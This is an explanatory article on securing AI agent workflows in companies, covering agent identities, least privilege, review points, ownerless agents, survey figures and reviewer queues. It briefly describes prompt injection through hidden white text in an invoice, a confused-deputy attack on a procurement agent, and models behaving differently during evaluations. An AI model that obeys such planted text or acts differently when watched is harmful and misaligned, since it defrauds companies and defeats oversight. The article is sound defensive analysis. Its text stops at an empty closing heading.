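# AI Agent Workflows in Companies and the Limits of Manual Security Review

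## What an agent workflow is and where it can be reviewed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling software tools. *Trustworthy agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" while it works on a task. A chatbot returns text for a person to use, while an agent with the right tools can read a company's mail, query its databases, change its records and send messages, whether or not anyone is watching.

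An agent workflow is a repeatable business task that one or more agents carry out, wholly or in part. Anthropic has also used "workflow" to mean nearly the opposite, a system in which programmers fix the path in code and the model only fills in the steps. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* uses the broader sense, which covers any task that software plans and drives at least partly without a person. The broader sense is more useful for security because a mostly scripted task with a single agent in the middle still contains steps that nobody wrote down.

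### One invoice from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer (an invented one) runs an agent in its accounts department. A supplier emails a PDF invoice for 440 boxes of bolts at €30 a box, €13,200 in all. The agent then does the following:

1. It opens the email and reads the invoice.
2. It looks up the order in the purchasing system and finds that the company ordered 400 boxes.
3. It searches the warehouse records, which show a delivery of 400 boxes.
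4. It drafts a payment of €12,000 in the accounting system.
5. It emails the supplier to ask about the other 40 boxes.

Each of these is an action, a single call by the agent to a tool. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with the instructions, actions and results in order. After each action, the model receives the result and picks the next action. This loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point. The model, not a programmer, put step 3 into the sequence. If the quantities on the invoice and the order had matched, the model might well have skipped that step, and if the invoice had lacked an order number, it might have searched through old correspondence instead. A clerk checks the day's payment drafts in the afternoon before releasing them to the bank, but the email to the supplier goes out immediately, without a check.

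Microsoft sells a more cautious product of this kind, the Payables Agent in its Business Central accounting software. It watches a mailbox, extracts the text from each PDF invoice, identifies the supplier and prepares a draft for a person Microsoft calls the agent supervisor. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* lists purchase order matching among the features it lacks, so the invented agent goes much further. The Payables Agent never posts an invoice without a person's approval, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*.

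### What the agent holds and whose authority it uses

The invoice agent has five tools: one reads mail, one sends it, two search the orders and the warehouse records, and one creates payment drafts. The tools use credentials, which are the keys or tokens each system requires for access. These credentials determine what data the agent can reach, in this case every order, every supplier's bank details and everything in the invoice mailbox.

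A long-lived key is often the fastest credential to set up. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo explain that such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can make the same calls. They add that companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

An agent can work under a person's authority or under its own. The crudest way to give it a person's authority is for an employee to share her password or run the agent in her own logged-in account. If a clerk named Anna does this, the accounting system records her as the author of every draft, and the agent can do anything she can, including much that invoice work doesn't require. NIST objects both to this excess access and to the shared record, because nobody can later tell her actions from the agent's.

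Delegated access is a controlled way for an agent to borrow an employee's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent identity* describes a procedure in which Anna signs in and the platform exchanges her token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the permissions she has delegated. The agent cannot access anything that Anna cannot. This suits an agent that organizes one employee's inbox, which is Microsoft's example. It suits the invoice agent less well, because invoices also arrive when Anna is not there to sign in.

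The alternative is a separate identity, an account that belongs to the agent and has permissions of its own. Microsoft recommends it for scheduled tasks and background processing. Under such an identity, a tool call in Microsoft's cloud goes through four stages:

- The platform proves to Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, that it may act for this class of agents.
- Entra issues a token for the particular agent.
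- The platform trades that token for another that works only with the target service.
- The target service checks the agent's assigned roles before it grants or denies access.

The Payables Agent has a user identity of its own in Business Central, and administrators choose its permissions.

A separate identity lets a company apply least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The invoice agent, for instance, must read supplier records but does not need to edit them. How much this restriction matters depends on the blast radius, which is how much data, money or infrastructure one action can affect if it goes wrong. A mistaken payment draft affects one invoice, while a changed bank account number in a supplier's record redirects every later payment meant for that supplier.

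An attacker could try to cause such a change through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a PDF invoice could contain a line of white text telling the agent to update the supplier's account number. This may work if the company simply copied Anna's role for the agent, but it achieves little if the agent has no right to edit supplier records.

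Giving agents separate identities also carries risk, because a person with few rights may be able to persuade an agent with more rights to do what that person could not do directly. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a fictional example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

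Agent identities may also be less separate than they look. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and Microsoft tells customers to assume that a compromise of it could do wider damage. Published agents get their own identities, but the credentials belong to the "blueprint" from which the platform creates those identities. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that a compromise of the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity created from it.

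### Why conventional security review fits poorly

Before language models, a company might have automated its invoices with a script. A security reviewer could read the script, list the systems it touched and in what order, test it, and approve it. The approval stayed valid until somebody changed the code. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* also describes traditional automation as having every step mapped in advance.

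An agent has no fixed list of action sequences to review. With five tools, a run of ten actions can follow 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly ten million. Most of them make no sense and the model would never produce them, but a reviewer cannot rule them out one at a time. The count also leaves out what the agent puts into each call, such as the amount, the recipient or the wording of an email.

The Payables Agent also works this way, despite its cautious design. It reads the labels and tooltips on Business Central's pages to decide what to click, rather than following steps hardcoded by Microsoft. When the software rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and try again with different input. This is convenient for the accounts department, but it also means that a validation error that would halt a simple script may not stop the agent.

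Testing helps less with an agent than with a script, because an agent that passes on one run may fail on the next. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because the model's output has a random element and partly because the surrounding data differ. It adds that some models behave differently during evaluations.

Permissions can also go out of date. If a system checks an agent's rights only once, at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an approval that no longer fits the situation. In *How AI agents are wrecking havoc in legacy security setups*, Thornell similarly criticizes role-based access, where a company puts a user in a group and reviews the group's permissions once a year. He argues that this worked for people in predictable jobs. Thornell has a commercial interest in this conclusion as field CTO of TrustLogix, a security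 vendor, but the government guidance contains much the same criticism of one-time checks.

Existing security practice is still useful here. Under the same government guidance, organisations should handle agents within their established security frameworks, and NIST regards most of the identity problems as decades old. An enforced permission holds whichever path the model takes. An agent without permission to edit supplier records cannot edit them on any of the ten million paths, unless it finds a vulnerability or a stray credential (NIST mentions both). But the reviewer can no longer work out from the design what the agent will do within its permissions.

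That loss makes permissions harder to set. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed. NIST has since released a summary of the comments it received and is still soliciting more, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI).

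### The four review points

Since no single inspection settles the matter, a company has four occasions on which to review an agent. For the invoice agent they look like this:

| Review point | Who reviews | What they see | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The security team, with the agent's owner in finance | Instructions, tools, permissions and test runs | Any harm in live use, by refusing the agent or cutting its access |
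| When code or configuration changes | The engineers or administrators who approve changes | The difference between the old and new versions, and fresh test results | The change going live |
| Before an action runs | A clerk or supervisor, or software in their place | One proposed action, sometimes with the agent's reasons | That action |
| After the run | Security operations staff or auditors | The trajectory, as far as the logs preserve it | Repetition and further damage |

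The deployment review checks the agent's design, access and owner before it goes live. Of the possible reviews, it can prevent the most problems but shows the least about what the agent will do. It is most useful for decisions about access, where the security team can remove the right to edit supplier records or insist that the agent only drafts payments. To assess behaviour, reviewers have to rely on tests. Microsoft reports that it tested the Payables Agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios and on malicious invoice content, but the FAQ gives no results, so a customer's reviewer can't tell from it how often the agent failed.

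A deployment review describes the agent as it was on that day. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, makes the general point in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*: AI components change constantly, while existing controls assume static assets. In the same article Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, recommends that every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration automatically trigger a set of test attacks, with human experts looking only at meaningful differences in the results. (1Password sells credential management, and Wang favours scoped, short-lived credentials as well.)

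Changes are hard to notice. A new sentence in the invoice agent's instructions can alter its behaviour as much as new code would, and it may not go through the engineers. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, anyone with the "Can Configure" setting in the agent's access list can configure it, and that could be someone in finance. Some changes happen outside the agent, as when other agents start to rely on its output.

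Review before an action is the only one of the four that can stop a particular bad payment without stopping the rest of the work. It is usually an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. The person sees little information. A clerk reviewing the €12,000 draft sees the amount, the supplier and perhaps the agent's explanation, which may be false if the agent has accepted a false instruction.

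The Payables Agent has a stronger check for new suppliers. It can create a supplier's record, but the record stays blocked until a person releases it. Microsoft notes that companies usually confirm a supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, which gives the reviewer evidence that didn't come from the agent. Checks like this take time, and people who receive too many approval prompts start to click "allow" by reflex. Software can make some of the decisions instead, for example by using a second model as an automated reviewer. A person can also interrupt a run partway, which prevents the remaining actions.

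After the run, a reviewer can in principle see everything that happened. The Payables Agent keeps a timeline of every step from the arrival of the email to the finished draft, and it has its own identity, so the reviewer can tell whether Anna or the agent made an entry. Logs of larger systems are harder to use. The Australian Signals Directorate describes them as long, repetitive and loosely structured, and warns that tools may act outside the boundary that the company monitors, so even a complete agent log may not show what a tool did. For the invoice with the 40 missing boxes, an auditor who reads the trajectory the same morning can still delete the payment draft, but it is too late to recall the email to the supplier, which was possible only for seconds after step 5. By the next day, the money may also have left the bank.

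## How agents multiply inside a company and lose their owners

None of these four reviews happens for an agent the security team doesn't know about. The invoice agent had an owner in finance and a deployment review. Many agents have neither, because an employee can now make one in an afternoon without a budget or a developer, and sometimes without thinking of it as software.

### How agents arrive

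One way agents multiply is through low-code builders, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which let a person describe an agent in ordinary language or assemble it from menus. According to March (2025), in *Microsoft Hits 1MN+ Custom AI Agent Milestone*, Microsoft's customers built more than a million custom agents in three months with Copilot Studio and the document-sharing system SharePoint, 130% more than in the previous quarter. This total counts an agent that someone tried once the same as one that a whole department relies on.

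Microsoft lets its own staff build agents, under rules that depend on the tool. Agents made with the SharePoint builder or the simple version of Copilot Studio can look things up but can't change anything in other systems. Microsoft doesn't review these beforehand, although its IT department handles requests to take one down. The full version of Copilot Studio can build agents that change data in other systems. Employees can share those with up to ten people without a review, but must pass a security and privacy review to publish them more widely. This seems a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it means that many agents at Microsoft have, by design, never had a deployment review.

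Agents also come inside software that a company has already bought. An update may add an agent builder to a project tracker or customer database long after anyone reviewed the security of the original purchase. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports how many such agents Nudge Security, which monitors companies' use of AI tools, found in its customers' systems. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half of these organizations had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own console and way of setting permissions, and the agents often worked through the login of whoever had made them.

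Coding agents arrive by a third route, as programs that developers run on their laptops. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its device-management tools would find and manage local agents on Windows machines, starting with OpenClaw and later adding GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Laptop monitoring misses agents inside a project tracker because they never run on a company device, and an inventory of cloud platforms may not include a program that a developer installed last week.

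Agents can also call or start other agents. In a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, 77% said their agents chain actions across other agents, tools and software interfaces in sequences no single team had designed. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* also reports that 12.5% could consistently trace such a chain from the first instruction to the outcome. Because the question grouped agents with ordinary tools, the 77% doesn't measure how often one agent creates another. When one does, the new agent may exist for only a minute, and it's not obvious who should count as its owner. The person who started the first agent may not know about the second.

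### One agent from creation to abandonment

Suppose Marta, a sales manager at the invented manufacturer, builds an agent in the customer database in February. It reads new complaints and posts a summary to her team's chat every morning. She clicks "allow" to give it access to her email and customer records. That click creates an OAuth grant, a standing permission for one program to use another on her behalf. Nobody asks her what the agent is for, so the only record of its purpose is its name, "Complaints digest". The agent uses her account, so the company's identity system has no new account to manage.

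In April a colleague asks whether the agent could also draft replies. Marta connects it to the contract files so that it can check each customer's discount. It's still called "Complaints digest", and nobody who reads the name would guess that it can see every negotiated price in the company.

Marta moves to purchasing in September. IT adjusts her access rights, but the agent may keep its old ones, a problem Nudge also describes. Her successor assumes the agent's daily summary is a feature of the database. The logs still record Marta's name each time the agent opens a contract, so to an auditor it would look as if a purchasing manager were reading sales contracts at six in the morning. By December the team has switched to another chat channel, and nobody reads the summary that the agent still writes every day.

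Marta leaves the company the following March. If the agent depends on her account, it probably stops when IT closes the account. If she used a separate key or a connection the whole team shares, the agent can keep running, but now no employee knows why it exists.

Everyone in this story acted reasonably. But nobody recorded the agent's purpose at the start, the access record was wrong by April, and the agent's owner was responsible for it in name only from September, six months before she left. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the same sequence in general terms and adds that a company is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally adopted.

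### Microsoft's half a million agents

Microsoft's use of agents is unusually well documented, largely because the company sells a product for this problem, Agent 365, at $15 per user per month. Its accounts of its own agents also serve as advertising for that product. *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, the March 2026 launch announcement, reports that Microsoft can see more than 500,000 agents internally. Over 28 days, these agents produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees.

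The agents averaged 0.13 responses each per day, so at most about 13% of them responded to anyone on an average day. The true share was probably much smaller, because use tends to concentrate on a few agents. If each active agent gave ten responses, for example, only 6,500 agents, or 1.3% of the total, would have been active.

I̶t̶ is worth being careful with this estimate.

 

Both figures are round minimums, and a "response" may leave out work that an agent does in the background without replying to anyone. The 500,000 may also include apps that are not agents, because *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026), a presentation by three members of Microsoft's IT department, gives the count as "500k+ Enabled M365 apps & agents". Still, the gap between the figures is so wide that most of the agents would be idle on a given day under any plausible correction.

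The same presentation lists about 200,000 Microsoft employees and 105,000 vendor staff, which works out to more than one and a half apps or agents per person. It also lists 557,000 Power Apps, small programs that staff build with an older low-code tool, so Microsoft has seen this kind of growth before.

The risk from an idle agent depends on how it gets its access. A simple lookup agent, limited to data that Copilot can already reach, adds little risk while idle. An agent with its own account or a stored key keeps its access while idle, and anyone who steals the key gets the same access. Microsoft's totals don't separate the two kinds of agent, so we can't tell from them how much unused access there is.

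Growth is also hard to measure from such totals. Microsoft says that tens of millions of agents appeared in its customers' registries within two months. Some were new, but others must have existed already and only became visible when the customer switched the registry on.

### What the registry records

An agent registry is a central list of a company's agents with their owners, access and status. Microsoft's Agent 365 fills in much of its registry automatically. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* lists the details shown for each agent as its owner, the platform it was created on, where it is published, its lifecycle state and its intended users. Microsoft's guidance for administrators adds capabilities, data sources, custom actions and permissions. An administrator can block an agent, delete it or assign it to a new owner from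 the same screen.

The registry flags an agent as ownerless when its creator has left the organization. This test would have missed Marta's agent for the six months she worked in purchasing. Usage data would not have helped much, because the agent was in use every morning. It would help find agents that nobody calls any more, which the registry also flags.

Identifying duplicates takes more judgement. Redmond Channel Partner reports that the registry helps administrators spot them but doesn't describe how. Two agents with the same data sources and intended users would be an obvious pair to check. In Microsoft's example, two teams each build an agent for personnel questions, and employees can't tell which one to believe. Microsoft's IT department therefore also talks to teams before they build and points them to an existing agent if one fits.

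The registry can only list agents that reach it through certain sources. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) lists these sources as Microsoft's AI platforms, partner companies' agents and agents that somebody registers through a programming interface. Powers and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their April slides, which described the monitoring of agents at Microsoft as having "partial blind spots".

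Finding an ownerless agent is of little use unless somebody then does something about it. The presentation sets out different rules for different tools:

| Where an employee built the agent | Does Microsoft enforce ownership? | Rule for keeping or deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Builder, without files or actions | No, because taking it over is low risk | Delete it if it has no owner |
| Agent Builder, with embedded files | Yes, and it needs a second owner once shared | Delete it if it has no owner |
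| SharePoint | Yes | Keep it while the site is compliant and attested |
| Copilot Studio, personal environment | Yes | Delete the environment when the owner leaves |
| Copilot Studio, custom environment | Yes | Keep it while the environment is compliant and attested |
| Professional developer tools | Not stated | Keep it while the registered application or service is compliant |

Attestation means that the people responsible for an agent periodically confirm that they still need it and still manage it properly. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* explains that an individual's agent is removed when that person leaves, while a team can keep its agent for as long as it continues to attest to it.

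Deleting an agent when its creator leaves prevents what happened with Marta's, but it can also break something her old team still uses. The obvious remedy is a second owner, and Microsoft's general policy is to have two owners per agent, one of them a full-time employee, though the first row of the table seems to be an exception. Some of this was still a plan in April. The slides list the method for several rules as "TBD" and use the future tense for the engine that handles ownerless agents. Redmond Channel Partner's later account still lists lifecycle support and automation among the unfinished parts.

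### Who looks after half a million agents

Microsoft began with five administrators who worked on agents part-time and met weekly. They came from the teams that run Microsoft 365: one for Teams, two for Power Platform, one for Viva and one with broad rights over the whole system. In a part of the presentation about what this arrangement missed, Powers and colleagues add six more roles:

- the Entra administrator, for agent identities
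- the Purview administrator, for data security
- the Defender administrator, for detecting and investigating threats
- the Exchange administrator, for agents with mailboxes
- the SharePoint and OneDrive administrator, for agents with files
- the Intune administrator, for agents that staff build on laptops

The list is long because an agent can be an account, a mailbox user, a collection of files and a program at once, and a different person already looked after each of those. The expanded team includes two full-time AI administrators.

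Microsoft has since been moving to divide responsibility among three groups: AI administrators, agent identity administrators, and the security, compliance and governance teams. All three use the same registry. Garima Tiwari, a product manager for Agent 365, told Redmond Channel Partner that the technology had been easier than setting up a weekly routine for these teams to make decisions from the same facts.

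These administrators may not know whether the sales department still needs a complaints digest. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio argues that the business leader who approved an agent should own its results and the security chief should own the limits on it. He says security ends up as the owner when nobody else is named. Nobody approved Marta's agent, so it would not have had an owner under his rule either.

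### What the surveys can show

Few companies publish as much about their agents as Microsoft, so most evidence about other companies comes from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. In the previous year, 82% had discovered at least one agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in how well they could see their company's agents. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents gave both answers.

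This may be only an apparent contradiction. The press release's heading implies that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents now, but the respondents reported having found them, and a company that searches harder will find more. The Alliance's explanation is that companies see enough for daily operations but not enough to be sure that nothing is missing. Each explanation could be true of different respondents.

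Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Other surveys have similar backers. Okta, which sells identity management, surveyed 306 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and 47% felt confident they could identify all their agents. Rubrik, which sells data recovery, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. Greenberg's *AI Agent Deployments Are Outpacing Security Posture* reports that 23% of them claimed full visibility and 86% expected agents to outpace their company's safeguards within a year.

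Put side by side, the answers about visibility vary enormously:

| Survey | Respondents | What they claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security's account, with comment from Illumio | 1,100 | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 | High visibility into agents | 68% |
| The same 1,100 respondents as in the first row | 1,100 | Ability to see and audit every action | 49% |
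| Okta | 306 | Confidence that they can identify all agents | 47% |
| Rubrik, in Greenberg's account | Over 1,600 | Full visibility into agents | 23% |
| Salt Labs, in ITPro's account | Over 380 | Ability to trace an agent's complete path consistently | 12.5% |

Much of this spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. Among the 1,100 people in the first row, the figure fell from 84% to 49% when the question became more exact, with no change of company or date. All these figures measure confidence, because respondents can't count agents they don't know about. Rubrik's researchers think even their 23% is too high.

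The meaning of "incident" varies just as much. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% reported an agent-related incident within a year, and none of those affected said it had done no material harm. Respondents may therefore have counted only harmful events and left out near misses. Three in four of the 1,100 respondents reported an AI-related "issue or warning sign", which is a much broader category. Salt Labs asked about actions that were unintended, unexpected or unauthorized, including suspected ones, and 49.8% reported them. Because the definitions differ, averaging these figures or reading a trend into them would be a mistake.

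Agent counts also depend on how respondents define an agent. Salt Labs found that 60% of respondents' organizations run more than ten, but one respondent may count every SharePoint lookup agent and another only those that act by themselves. National comparisons are even weaker, since Okta's statements about American security chiefs rest on about 43 people, or 14.1% of its sample.

I'd put more weight on answers about things that a respondent can simply know.

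In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Respondents may interpret "formal" differently, but a security executive should know whether such a process exists and has no obvious reason to deny it. Okta found that 21% of organizations govern agents' access through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions, and that 20% leave managing agents to whichever team deployed them.

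Nudge's counts come from software, so they don't rely on self-reporting. But they cover only the agents that Nudge's product can detect, in companies that had some reason to buy it.

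## Why the review queue grows: arrivals, capacity and waiting time

A company that has found all its agents still has to review what they do, and its reviewers have only so many hours. The work waiting for them forms a queue, whether it consists of payment drafts, configuration changes or finished trajectories. Four quantities describe it:

- The arrival rate is the number of items that reach the reviewers in a day.
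- The time per review is how long one reviewer spends on one item.
- Capacity is the number of items the whole team can clear in a day.
- Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by capacity.

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue with the wait:

items waiting = arrival rate × average waiting time

If 200 payment drafts a day reach an accounts department and each waits half a day, then on average 100 drafts are waiting. By the same rule, known as Little's law, a manager who counts 600 waiting drafts, with 200 arriving each day, can infer an average wait of three days without timing any of them. The law holds however irregular the arrivals are, as long as the queue isn't growing indefinitely.

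### Why delays start before capacity runs out

A team needs more capacity than its average workload requires, because items arrive at uneven intervals and take different amounts of time to review. A reviewer who is idle for ten minutes at nine o'clock can't use those minutes at eleven, when twenty items arrive together. The busier she is, the less spare time she has to clear a burst, and any items left over are still waiting when the next burst arrives.

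For one reviewer, with items arriving at random and review times that vary widely around their average, the textbook formula is:

average wait = time per review × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At two minutes a review, she can clear 240 items in an eight-hour day, and the formula gives these waits before a review begins:

| Items arriving per day | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 2 minutes |
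| 192 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 216 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 228 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| about 238 | 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

Between the last two rows, ten more items a day make the wait five times as long. These waits are long-run averages, and at 99% utilisation the queue would take months to settle at its average. A larger team has shorter waits at the same utilisation. With three reviewers sharing one queue at 90%, an item waits about five minutes instead of 18, though waits still climb steeply near full capacity.

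Agents may well produce worse bursts than the formula assumes, because many run on a schedule. If a hundred of them start at six in the morning, as Marta's complaints digest did, their requests will already be waiting when the reviewers arrive.

### An invented firm with 100,000 actions a day

A hypothetical firm runs 2,000 agents, each taking 50 consequential actions a day, such as sending a message or changing a record. That makes 100,000 actions a day. If one person can review 240 a day, the firm would need about 417 reviewers to check them all, or roughly one for every five agents.

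Even this estimate assumes that reviewers do nothing else all day. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) describes a survey by the software vendor Flux in which only about one developer in ten spent more than 40% of the working week on code review. If the firm's reviewers could spend 40% of their day on review, full review would require about 1,042 of them.

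The firm lets software decide most cases and escalates 1% to its three human reviewers. Each day 1,000 escalated actions arrive and the reviewers clear 720, so the backlog grows by 280. After 20 working days, 5,600 actions are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait nearly eight working days (5,600 ÷ 720). Each further day adds about three working hours to the wait. Little's law doesn't apply directly here because the queue never stops growing.

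A fourth reviewer would raise capacity to 960 a day, and the backlog would still grow by 40 a day. A fifth would raise capacity to 1,200, enough to clear the backlog of 5,600 in 28 working days if nobody added agents in the meantime. An employee can build an agent in an afternoon, while adding a reviewer requires a budget and a hiring process, and the company may not have the budget. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* describes a survey by the security company CybaVerse about a related queue, the software flaws that AI helps attackers find. More than two-thirds of the security professionals surveyed said their employer couldn't afford the extra work.

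### What an overloaded team does

If the firm hires nobody and keeps escalating 1%, its reviewers have four options. The first is to let the queue grow. If an agent needs approval before it acts, it will sit idle for eight days, and whoever relies on it will complain. If the review comes after the run, nobody will complain, but a harmful action can go unnoticed for eight days.

Reviewers can also keep up with 1,000 items by skimming, which means cutting each review from 120 seconds to 86. That would hardly feel negligent, but it would leave them at 100% utilisation. Any burst of arrivals would still create a backlog, and the obvious response would be to shorten reviews further.

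The team can also cut back on review more openly, by reviewing 720 actions properly and skipping the other 280. This can be reasonable if someone chooses the 280 deliberately, but it is much less so if they are just the actions left at the end of the week.

Finally, the team can grant standing permission, for example by letting the invoice agent email any existing supplier without asking. This cuts arrivals, and the firm would need to exempt at least 28% of its escalated actions this way. Unlike a skipped review, a standing permission stays in force after the busy week that prompted it, and it covers emails that nobody foresaw when granting it. It may still be the best of the four options if it is based on a carefully considered rule.

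### A software company that tripled its arrivals

Software development offers the best test of this account because programmers' platforms record when each change arrives, who reviews it and when it is merged into the main program. Developers submit changes in bundles called pull requests, which others check before they are merged. A pull request waits in the same kind of queue as an agent action, although it is much bigger and its reviewers look for ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

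*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use raised the number by a factor of about 1.46. The number of active developers also grew, so total volume reached 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its baseline, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled, whatever the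 cause.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by AI software | about 19% | about 84% |

Arrivals tripled, but careful review per person stayed level, with the median reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout. The second row therefore doesn't mean that people stopped reviewing carefully. Reviewers handled some of the extra load with silent approvals, which doubled per reviewer, and no person reviewed the rest. By a rough calculation, the company merged or closed about nine times as many unreviewed changes as before.

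He et al. measured the time within which nine out of ten merged changes went from first commit (a saved batch of edits) to merge. It rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026 because the company sent fewer changes through the slow queue for human review. For changes that received a human review with comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, which amounts to giving them permission in advance.

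The extra delay for AI-labelled changes came mainly after the first human review, whereas a simple queue should cause delay before it. These changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes of similar size, although they needed no more rounds of revision. Perhaps reviewers with many open pull requests take longer to return to each one, but the study doesn't test this.

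These results come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and unusual enthusiasm for the tools, and the researchers regard its productivity gain as closer to an upper bound than an average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and finds a similar decline among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, another person had reviewed about half of their merged pull requests. That share later fell below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to 40%, so some of the overall drop came from a change in which projects the data included. AI-written changes in general also received less human review than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors differently.

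### Why flat revert rates matter, and where they fail

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. We would expect that share to have risen if thinner review had let many more broken changes through. In the two weeks after merging AI-labelled changes, developers opened more bug fixes in the same place, but they also opened more new features, by about the same margin, so the extra fixes seem to reflect busy developers more than faulty changes.

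This is evidence against the idea that less human review quickly produces worse software. The AI reviewers may have caught the obvious faults, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught many. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The merge rate is a little less reassuring. It fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues call the rate essentially flat. Total reverts can also rise even if the revert rate stays flat. Using their model, the researchers estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer are 1.4 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

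The revert rate is a poor measure of security because developers undo a change only after they notice a problem. Suppose a new page in a customer portal doesn't check whether the person requesting an invoice is allowed to see it. The page works for honest customers, so nobody has a reason to revert it until an attacker or a tester tries someone else's invoice number, which may happen a year later or never. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents of this kind.

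There is some reason to expect such flaws. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security vendor Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that their code's pass rate on security stayed at 56%. Veracode sells code testing, and its figure covers the code models write, not the code companies ship. Neither this figure nor the revert rate measures how many flaws got past the reviewers at this company.

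### From written code to released software

If people are the bottleneck in software production, writing code faster should increase output more at the early stages than at the late ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

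Commits rose by about 40% with tools that complete a line of code as the developer types. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, but releases rose by only 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures aren't quite comparable. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. It is fairer to compare figures for the same kind of tool. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

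Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. Any value below 1 means they are mainly complements. With a value this low, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only a limited amount.

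The human stages include review, but also testing, polishing and deciding what customers want. The number of releases might also grow slowly without any queue, because each release can contain many more changes than before. The study therefore supports the general idea of a human bottleneck but doesn't show how much of it is review. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where many agent workflows run.

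### What security leaders report

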